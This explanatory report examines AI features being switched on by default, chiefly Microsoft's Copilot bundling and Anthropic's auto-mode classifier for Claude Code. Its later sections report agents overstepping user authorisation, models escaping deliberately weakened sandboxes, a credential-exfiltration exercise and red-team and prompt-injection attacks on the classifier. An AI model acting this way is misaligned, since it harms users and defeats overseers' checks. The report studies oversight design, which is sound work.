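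An employer is generally entitled to choose its staff's software, so a vendor doesn't need to ask each employee as it might ask someone with a personal account. This assumes the employer actually made a choice. If no one there read the notice, the vendor made the decision, but the employer still has to answer to its staff and customers for what happens to their data. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into* credits this objection to Proton, which said of flex routing that Microsoft had put the burden of compliance on customers who might not know the feature was on. Proton sells competing software, but its objection is reasonable. A customer whose details are in a company's spreadsheet has even less say, since they have no setting to change and will never see the notice.

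Asking for an explicit choice is less of a burden in workplace software than in consumer products, because one administrator can answer for everyone and employees don't have to deal with another pop-up. GitHub could do this under the change it is considering, but it would still have to decide what to do about companies that never answer. If it kept new models off for them, some developers would have to wait, but they would notice what was missing and could ask their administrator to decide. Developers are much less likely to ask for a decision about a model that is already on.

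## Why do companies switch AI features on by default?

Turning a feature on by default brings it to people who would never have looked for it, and the company can profit from that. The company can charge more for a plan that includes the feature, and customers who come to rely on it are less likely to leave. The feature's developers may also believe that it helps users. Companies rarely publish their internal discussions of these reasons, so some of the best evidence comes from court cases.

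### Microsoft 365 and the plan without Copilot

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised their annual prices from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for Personal and from 139 to 179 for Family. Customers whose plans renewed automatically would pay the new price from their next renewal unless they acted. Microsoft extended the change to other countries in January 2025. It expected Copilot to reach most of its 84 million consumer subscribers, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*.

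Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft a year later. It alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that two emails to about 2.7 million customers and a blog post together gave the impression that subscribers had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. The ACCC says they could also move to a "Classic" plan, with the old features at the old price and no Copilot, but saw this offer only after selecting "Cancel subscription".

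In its *Concise Statement* (2025), filed with the court, the ACCC also alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plans to increase uptake of Copilot, "which Microsoft US knew many consumers were sceptical of". If the ACCC proves this, it will be unusually direct evidence of a company using a default to get around its customers' reluctance. But the filing doesn't quote any internal documents to support the claim.

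Companies have a financial incentive to bundle AI features. If all 2.7 million customers had been on annual plans and had renewed at the new price, Microsoft would have collected an extra 108 to 135 million Australian dollars a year. The true figure depends on how many paid monthly, cancelled or found the Classic plan. Bundling can also lead people to more expensive plans. The ordinary plans include a monthly allowance of AI credits, according to ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft 365, rincaro con Copilot*. Someone who gets used to Copilot and runs out can pay for more. In Italy, a Premium plan with extended use of Copilot costs €219 a year, compared with €99 for Personal, according to QuiFinanza's *Microsoft aumenta i prezzi, in Italia interviene l'Antitrust* (2026).

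Microsoft had filed its defence by 20 July 2026, when the Australian law firm Maddocks analysed it in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). The company admits that the emails and the blog post didn't mention the Classic plans. It argues that new features are the essence of a software subscription, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people about to leave. It also says these were the first price rises in about a decade, apart from currency adjustments. The court apparently hadn't ruled by early December.

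People who subscribe to software expect it to change, so Microsoft's first argument is a fair defence of adding Copilot. But it doesn't explain why the emails left out the cheaper plan, and Maddocks expects the company to have difficulty on that point. At the time, Copilot mostly helped people draft, edit and analyse documents, so the case is better evidence about selling AI by default than about giving it more autonomy.

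### What Google paid to be the default

The value of a default position is best documented for search engines. In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and in browsers. AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against Google* quotes him as calling the default "extremely valuable real estate", because many users stick with it. Those users gave Google billions of searches a day, and the advertising revenue and data that came with them. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, almost double its payment in 2020, according to *Google antitrust search apple microsoft bing ruling breakdown*.

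That sum doesn't measure how many people a default persuades, because Google was sharing advertising revenue from people who would have chosen it anyway. It was also paying Apple to keep competitors out of the same position. Mehta (2025) found in his later remedies decision in *United States v. Google LLC* that the agreements had harmed competition.

AI companies now have a similar reason to want their assistant to be the first one a person uses. Robertson, covering the Google hearings for The Verge, reported that a US Department of Justice lawyer extended his argument about paid defaults to Google's assistant, Gemini. According to The Verge's *Us v google search antitrust case updates*, Mehta was concerned that Google could gain an advantage by requiring phone makers to install Gemini if they wanted Maps and YouTube. But he allowed Google to keep paying for the placement of its generative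 AI products, Peters reports in *Google apple search deal us doj antitrust case remedies*. A group of states has asked an appeals court to ban payments for default positions in search, warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the appeal in January 2027.

Being first may matter even more for an assistant with memory than for a search engine. People can switch search engines in a minute and lose very little, but someone who leaves an assistant after a year loses the information it has saved about them.

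The evidence that AI companies switch features on by default to collect data is weaker. More users produce more material for finding faults and training models, but privacy settings can limit what a company may use. When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without auto mode, it included only accounts that had agreed to have their data used this way. Anthropic didn't give data collection as a reason when it announced the new default.

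### Do auto mode's users get more done?

Autonomy features can make people use a product for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, on average, than it did under the previous default. A large increase was almost certain once Anthropic removed most of the prompts, so the figure isn't evidence that the extra work was useful. It still shows why autonomy is commercially appealing, since an agent that can work overnight gives customers more reason to keep their subscription, and customers who pay by usage will pay for the additional work.

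Anthropic also says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code). It doesn't explain how it calculated the figure or exactly whom it compared these users with.

If it compared people who had adopted auto mode with people who hadn't, the two groups probably differed from the start. For example, if future adopters submitted ten pull requests a week before auto mode existed and everyone else submitted eight, the adopters were already 25% ahead. Anthropic's own research from February found that experienced users already tended to give Claude Code more freedom, which makes such a difference likely. Teams that adopted auto mode may also have had better automated tests, or have switched to a newer model at the same time.

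Pull request counts are also a flawed measure, because a developer can split one change into two, and more pull requests can leave colleagues with more to review. A randomised test of the default would give a much better answer, especially if it measured how much useful code each group produced. Auto mode may well make developers more productive, since waiting for someone to click "yes" wastes time, but the published figure can't show by how much.

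Shared settings can also save work. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, told Vorwerck that maintaining lists of approved commands by hand had been tedious, and that he had more confidence in the agents because the company's workflows were now fairly standard. A software maker presumably saves work too, since its support staff have fewer combinations of settings to understand. But Anthropic still has to support Manual mode and several other modes, so its savings may be small.

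There is reasonable evidence that Anthropic believes in the feature. It made auto mode the default for its own staff in Claude Code, which puts its own code and computers at risk if the classifier fails. Some customers wanted something similar before auto mode existed. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building a tool that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person, but dropped it when auto mode came out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional post, so their views don't show what a typical user thinks.

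### What makes companies hold back

Computing costs give companies a reason to be cautious about switching AI on by default. A search usually costs Google little and may earn it advertising revenue, whereas every request to an AI assistant uses expensive computing power. Microsoft limits this cost with credits and covers some of it with higher prices. But a customer who pays a flat fee for Copilot and never opens it costs Microsoft almost nothing, so including AI for people who don't want it can be profitable. Cost should discourage a company more when the feature runs all the time, as auto mode's classifier does. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for that classifier's checks.

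Security problems and public criticism can change a company's plans before release. Microsoft, for example, made Windows Recall opt-in after security researchers objected.

Business customers can insist on control because each contract may cover hundreds or thousands of users. Before auto mode, Nuro considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip all permission prompts, and its engineers still forbid the most destructive commands. Garner's Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If a vendor removed these controls, such customers would have a good reason to choose another product.

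Regulators in several countries have put pressure on Microsoft. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in June 2026 into whether the company had imposed a more expensive plan "come opzione di default" (as the default option), according to Sky TG24's *Antitrust indaga su aumento prezzo per il servizio 'Microsoft 365'* (2026). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on 27 July. It has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). In Britain, existing customers got Copilot at no extra cost until their subscription ended. Microsoft then automatically moved them to a plan that cost £25 a year more than Classic, unless they chose another plan or left. New Zealand's regulator decided not to investigate a similar complaint, according to Consumer NZ.

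The possible penalties vary widely. In Australia, the maximum for each breach is at least 50 million Australian dollars and can be three times the benefit the company gained, which could make a misleading default unprofitable. The CMA had imposed only about £6.2 million in total fines under the consumer powers it gained in April 2025. All three investigations concern what Microsoft told people about plans and prices, so a company that switched on a free feature with an equally poor explanation might not face the same kind of case.

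Soon after the ACCC sued it in Australia, Microsoft apologised, told about 3 million customers about the Classic plans and offered refunds to those who switched, according to Maruccia, in *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*. But it didn't change the default. In the email that Bruce D (2025) posted on Microsoft's forum, the first option was to stay on the current plan with Copilot, so customers who ignored the email kept Copilot and the higher price. Microsoft did change the default for Recall, so people who did nothing no longer got that feature.

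### Do these incentives make companies move too early?

A company turns a feature on by default too early if it doesn't yet have good evidence that the feature suits people who didn't choose it. If commercial pressure often caused this, companies would turn on unfinished features by default, make them hard to refuse, and give more cautious settings to customers with more bargaining power.

Microsoft turned on Copilot in SharePoint while it was still a preview, and Apple switched on AI features still labelled beta. Microsoft's Classic plans were hard to find. Anthropic gave Enterprise customers more time than individual subscribers, even though both groups would get the same auto mode. Large organisations have legal duties and complicated systems that justify a delay, but a freelance developer can lose just as much work and has far less influence over Anthropic.

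Other decisions fit the claim less well. GitHub leaves preview models out of its default policy, and Anthropic finished auto mode's preview and ran outside tests before changing the default. Microsoft and Google want people to use their agents, yet Windows keeps its agent features off by default and Chrome asks the user to approve a plan first. These companies seem to be more careful when an agent could do obvious damage that people would blame on them. If so, memory and other features whose harm is hard to see are more worrying.

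Counting reversals wouldn't settle the question, because a company that postpones a default may leave no public record, and a bad default leaves none if its victims never discover the harm. The evidence so far indicates that the prospect of higher revenue gave Microsoft a reason to make Copilot hard to refuse, but nobody has shown that similar pressure made Anthropic change auto mode's default too soon.

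Microsoft's apology could provide a better test, because the company told millions of people paying for Copilot that they could drop it and get money back. If many switched to Classic, the default had been keeping them in a plan they didn't want. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because staying with Copilot still required no action. Microsoft should know how many switched, and the Australian case may make the number public.

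## Are cautious defaults always safer?

A default that asks people to approve every action can be less safe than one that asks less often, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic made this argument in August 2026 when it replaced Claude Code's permission prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic has good evidence against asking a person about every action, but it compared auto mode only with manual prompts and with no checks at all. Some cautious defaults, such as sandboxes, don't depend on anyone's attention.

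### Why people stop reading warnings

A permission prompt protects people only if they read it and are prepared to refuse. When nearly every prompt is for something harmless, people learn to approve without reading because it saves time and is usually right. They then approve the rare dangerous action without reading it too. Some people switch the prompts off, which leaves them with less protection than a milder default would have. Those who never open the settings keep clicking through prompts and miss an automated check that might have served them better.

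Browser makers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares agents' prompts with browser warnings about a website's security certificate, and says that users click through more than 90% of those warnings. In 2013, a field study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox found lower and more varied rates. Users continued past about 70% of certificate warnings in Chrome and a third in Firefox. For malware and phishing warnings, the rates were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Harmless websites often trigger certificate warnings, so people had more reason to ignore those.

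Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In a 2012 study by Felt and other researchers, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list while installing an app. In the study's online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Google later changed Android so that apps ask for sensitive permissions during use, which makes it easier to see what each request is for.

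A coding agent can ask for permission far more often than a browser or a phone. Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and they note that one request to Claude Code can produce dozens of approval prompts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers may get used to approving risky actions without reviewing them.

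### What Claude Code users did with their prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. If nearly all the prompts are for safe actions, a developer who reads every one will also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic contrasts this with how users respond when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan. They reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to refuse the agent when they have read what it proposes. But most reasons for rejecting a plan, such as disliking its design, don't involve danger. The contrast suggests that users pay more attention to plans than to prompts, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

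Users' settings are more direct evidence that the prompts led people to reduce their own protection. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Among active users of the terminal program, 49.5% had written at least one rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these percentages cover all users or only those with a rule, so the share with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24% of users. Anthropic also says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

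Some of these figures probably overstate the danger. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, but people can choose that option for harmless commands. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much less risky. Even so, the manual default wasn't protecting many of the people it was meant for.

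Making auto mode the default helps some of these users more than others. For developers with very broad rules, a classifier now checks the commands that those rules let through. Developers who had saved "bypass" as their starting mode had given up the most protection, and they keep that mode unless they accept the offer to switch. The new default may help future users more, because they will have less reason to turn the checks off.

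### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic's best evidence that people miss dangerous commands comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

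The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by auto mode and six only by the testers, which means both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

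Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have achieved very little in this test. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers caught, so even those testers would have lost little by leaving the decision to it.

An agent that works without interruption can also do more, including more harm. The testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. At those rates, auto mode would lose its advantage only if it led the agent to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. People do give longer tasks to an agent that doesn't interrupt them, but an eightfold increase is still a wide margin.

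Approval fatigue was visible within the sessions. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, though, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. The testers also had little to lose because the project wasn't theirs, and a developer with valuable files on the computer might read more carefully. But people may also take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so the testers' 13.6% block rate could be too low or too high for ordinary work.

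The test was probably also easier for the classifier than real use. A dangerous command swapped into a session is likely to have little to do with what the tester asked for, so it is easier to recognise as unauthorised than an agent's real mistakes, which often look like part of the task. In its announcement, Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it tested, or how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, although in Anthropic's March tests the classifier wrongly blocked very few of employees' ordinary actions.

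### Real mistakes and real sessions

The March tests included harder cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

In most of the real cases the classifier missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who tells the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had skipped all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. The later experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

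Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

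These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often each mode leads to harm overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. With the percentages Anthropic reported, there would be 63 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. If the systems instead flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and how many it flagged.

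The two groups of users also differed, because people still had to opt in to auto mode in May and June. Some of those who did may have followed Anthropic's launch advice to work in isolated environments. They may also have been more experienced or given the agent more ambitious tasks. The model that graded the sessions could have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate, or that people who get it by default will do equally well.

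### What outside testers found

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

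The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include the ones Anthropic had seen while making the changes, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in everyday use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But without auto mode and with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still just 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of three models faced the full set. The test is therefore much better evidence that the models resist prompt injection than that auto mode prevents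 it.

The benefit of an automatic reviewer was clearer in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic published these figures shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, so they may no longer apply.

The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current model. *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a post on the website of a company that sells agent controls, cites figures Anthropic published in May. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the rate was 5% to 6%.

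The day after Anthropic announced the new default, Willison, the developer who had criticised ChatGPT's memory, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. On 27 August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

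The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tested three versions of the attack only five times each, with success rates from 60% to 80%. Willison accepted a correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the attacker. That makes the result easier to reconcile with the Trajectory Labs test, but the harm to a user who lost control of their computer would be the same.

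Anthropic replied, in Rehberger's paraphrase, that auto mode was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The August announcement also acknowledged that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, but it emphasised the favourable results far more. A best-effort check can still be a sensible default, since manual prompts don't guarantee security either. But people who get the check by default should be able to learn its limits without reading a security researcher's blog.

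Independent testing is harder than it needs to be. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, had to measure auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't offer it separately or release its source code. The researchers could score it only on actions the agent attempted, so they had fewer results for auto mode than for the other defences.

### When the request is ambiguous

Auto mode's least favourable independent result comes from a test of ordinary requests with unclear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling an old job or deleting unused files. The user had authorised some targets but not other, similar ones. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

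Of those 115 actions, 51 never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit most files in the project folder without a check. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files there, and the agent sometimes edited the records directly when it couldn't find the usual command. But the classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did check, about 70%, and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

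Ji and colleagues warn against applying the 81% figure to everyday work. They made the tasks deliberately ambiguous and ran each one once with a single model, Sonnet 4.6. They also used a model to label unsafe actions, although a human checker agreed with the labels in 44 of 50 cases. The results date from April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about users' projects and moved it to a newer model. The current version could do considerably better.

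Nobody in the study reviewed the same actions by hand, so it can't show whether developers would have done better than auto mode. Developers would have had one clear advantage because they usually know which job they meant to cancel, while the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. Wang, Li and Tian argue that agents need human involvement because even a perfect model can't recover information the user never gave it.

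A short question from the agent would often clear up the ambiguity. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions rely on them. In such cases, Anthropic may be discouraging useful questions as well as unnecessary prompts.

### Which cautious defaults does the argument defeat?

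Asking for approval before every action is a poor general default. It wastes people's attention on harmless commands and leads some to remove the checks altogether. In Anthropic's experiment, it also failed to stop most of the obviously dangerous commands. Manual mode still makes sense for someone who will read the prompts during a short, delicate job. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

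A company can still have its agent ask for approval before the few actions that are hard to undo. Claude Duet, an agent that Anthropic offered through a waiting list in October 2026, can work in a user's connected accounts while the user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet asks before making payments, deleting information or sending potentially sensitive messages. It can't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Anthropic called approval fatigue "a serious issue" for Duet as well, and promised to keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

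People should judge these requests better than the testers judged shell commands, because a payment request that names the recipient is easier to understand than a line of code and concerns the user's own money. Anthropic's experiment didn't test such requests, so the improvement is plausible but unproven. It would also disappear if Duet sent fifty requests a day.

The argument doesn't apply to sandboxes either, because they limit what an agent can reach whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A classifier mainly makes failure less likely, while a sandbox limits the damage. Sandboxes can also reduce approval fatigue. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

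A sandbox also helps when the dangerous instruction comes from the user, because a classifier may treat that instruction as permission. In an Anthropic security exercise that nate describes, testers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt telling it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment would reliably stop this. NVIDIA's security testers likewise consider it mandatory to limit an agent's network access and its ability to write files outside the project.

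OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a cautious default that still allows a lot of work. The agent can edit the project, but network access is off, so it can't upload private data directly or download software without further permission. Anthropic fairly objects that sandboxes need configuring for each new capability. A developer who gets tired of this may turn the sandbox off, just as others turned off the prompts. A sandbox therefore needs sensible starting limits as much as a classifier does.

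Sandboxes also have weaknesses. OpenAI warns that an agent may still be able to read sensitive files elsewhere on the computer, and that it could plant harmful code in the project which another program later runs outside the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and found that recent ones reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. It used auto mode as one remedy. A sandbox and a classifier can each stop some failures that the other misses, so Anthropic's evidence for auto mode does not justify going without a sandbox.

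Leaving a feature off doesn't cause approval fatigue, because a feature that isn't running shows no approval prompts. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, developers were already using the agent to run commands, and the company was choosing who would check those commands. By contrast, someone who leaves Windows Recall off has no archive of screenshots for an attacker to steal. They may miss a useful feature, but they aren't clicking through warnings or looking for a way around them. A company that cited approval fatigue as a reason to turn on memory or a browser agent would first have to show that people without the feature were doing something more dangerous instead.

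## Who reviews the step to default-on today?

The company that changes a default usually also reviews the change and decides how much of the review to publish. Anthropic released test results a week before auto mode became Claude Code's default, while Egnyte, which sells file storage and sharing to businesses, announced its own change in two sentences. Legally required reviews mostly concern personal data. A new default that might delete someone's work usually needs no outside approval.

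### What four companies published

| Change | What the company published, and when | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code starts in auto mode (August 2026) | A long article, seven days earlier | Its own and those of two outside firms |
| Copilot in SharePoint becomes opt-out (June 2026) | A notice to administrators, about a month earlier | None |
| VS Code makes Autopilot available by default (June 2026) | Release notes, with the new version | None |
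| Egnyte turns on agent mode (April 2026) | A short release note, dated the day by which everyone would have the change | None |

Anthropic said it had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Because it also published figures and named the outside firms, critics such as Willison could argue about specific results.

The outside firms attacked auto mode to find its weaknesses, but Anthropic doesn't report asking them whether to turn it on for people who hadn't chosen it. Anthropic arranged the tests, made the decision and wrote the account of both. It didn't name who had approved the change or say what result would have stopped it. It described three dangerous actions that auto mode had blocked while its own staff were using it, including an attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs).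 It gave no similar examples of actions that auto mode had wrongly allowed, although it reported how often the classifier missed them in tests. It added no new data to the article when it announced the same default for most Claude apps in October.

Microsoft gave SharePoint administrators less information in *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* (2026). In a table of compliance considerations, it explained that the agent would generate and modify content and process existing files, and that administrators could opt out. This could help an administrator decide what to check, but Microsoft included no evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes. It suggested reviewing busy or heavily customised sites, but only to see how the new button might affect them.

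An administrator could try the agent on a few sites first, but the results might not stay valid for long because Microsoft planned to launch it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Reasoning model and keep adopting newer models, without letting customers choose. Microsoft warns in its documentation that it hasn't tested the agent in languages outside a supported list. It presumably tested the supported languages, but the documentation doesn't include the results.

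Microsoft named the settings that control Autopilot in VS Code but published no tests. It had less to justify than Anthropic, because developers still had to select Autopilot themselves.

Egnyte told its customers the least. On agent mode, Egnyte's *AI Assistant* (2026) says only that users can start using it immediately without enabling it by hand. It doesn't specify whether the assistant now handles every request as an agent or whether agent mode is just easier to select. The same note announces a new AI model and says government customers will get newer models only once these meet federal requirements, but it mentions no such condition for agent mode. Egnyte may well have tested the change, but its customers couldn't tell from the announcement.

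### A project that kept the prompts

The developers of PegasusAI Studio, which lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers, have published their reasons for not taking the step to default-on. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes changes but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The developers haven't moved any type of action to autopilot.

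Before letting the agent resubmit a failed computation after repairing it, for example, the developers want evidence that it can do this reliably without human correction. Studio therefore records each failed run, including whether the user asked the assistant for help and whether a later run succeeded. It then asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. When they wrote the paper, the developers hadn't yet collected any of this feedback for evaluation.

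In one of several impressive successes, the agent repaired a workflow that reconstructs images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The workflow failed twice, then ran without errors less than an hour after the first failure, and the user typed only two prompts. Thareja and colleagues don't treat these successes as grounds for more autonomy. They picked the cases themselves, and most of Studio's users so far were its developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

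Their caution applies only to some actions. The agent can already edit files in the user's project folders without asking, so "approve" includes some unattended work. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because it could loosen its own permissions by changing its configuration there. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

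A university project can wait more easily than a company with competitors. Thareja and colleagues also don't specify how many successful repairs would be enough, so nobody can yet tell whether the agent is close to being given more freedom. But their plan to judge each type of action separately has a clear advantage, because a good record at fixing failed computations would justify letting the agent fix more of them without also letting it change files elsewhere.

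### How Meta reviews a launch

Companies seldom publish their internal launch reviews. Kubernetes and Chromium conduct much of their review in public, but they are open-source projects. More is known about Meta's reviews, partly because journalists obtained internal documents.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, a product team couldn't release an update to billions of users until human reviewers approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to request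 a human review.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them mainly on other things. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

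Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed this account. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, he says that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. According to Sherman, people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the system applies them and sends anything they don't cover to a person.

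The two accounts differ more about who is actually making the decision than about the procedure. Sherman's version could work well for changes of default if Meta used the questionnaire to ask whether a change switches something on for people who haven't chosen it, and sent every "yes" to a human reviewer. Neither account says whether Meta asks this. If it doesn't, a new default could easily pass as routine, because the feature already exists and may have had a full review when it was opt-in.

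Meta has also reduced the staff available for such reviews. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported number at more than 100. Automation could leave the remaining reviewers more time for difficult cases, but only if it identifies those cases correctly.

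### The orders against Facebook

Meta can't simply abolish its privacy reviews, because an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires them. The first order took effect in 2012, after Facebook settled a complaint about a change of settings. The FTC alleged that in December 2009 Facebook had made public some information that users might have set to private, such as their friend lists, without warning them or asking permission.

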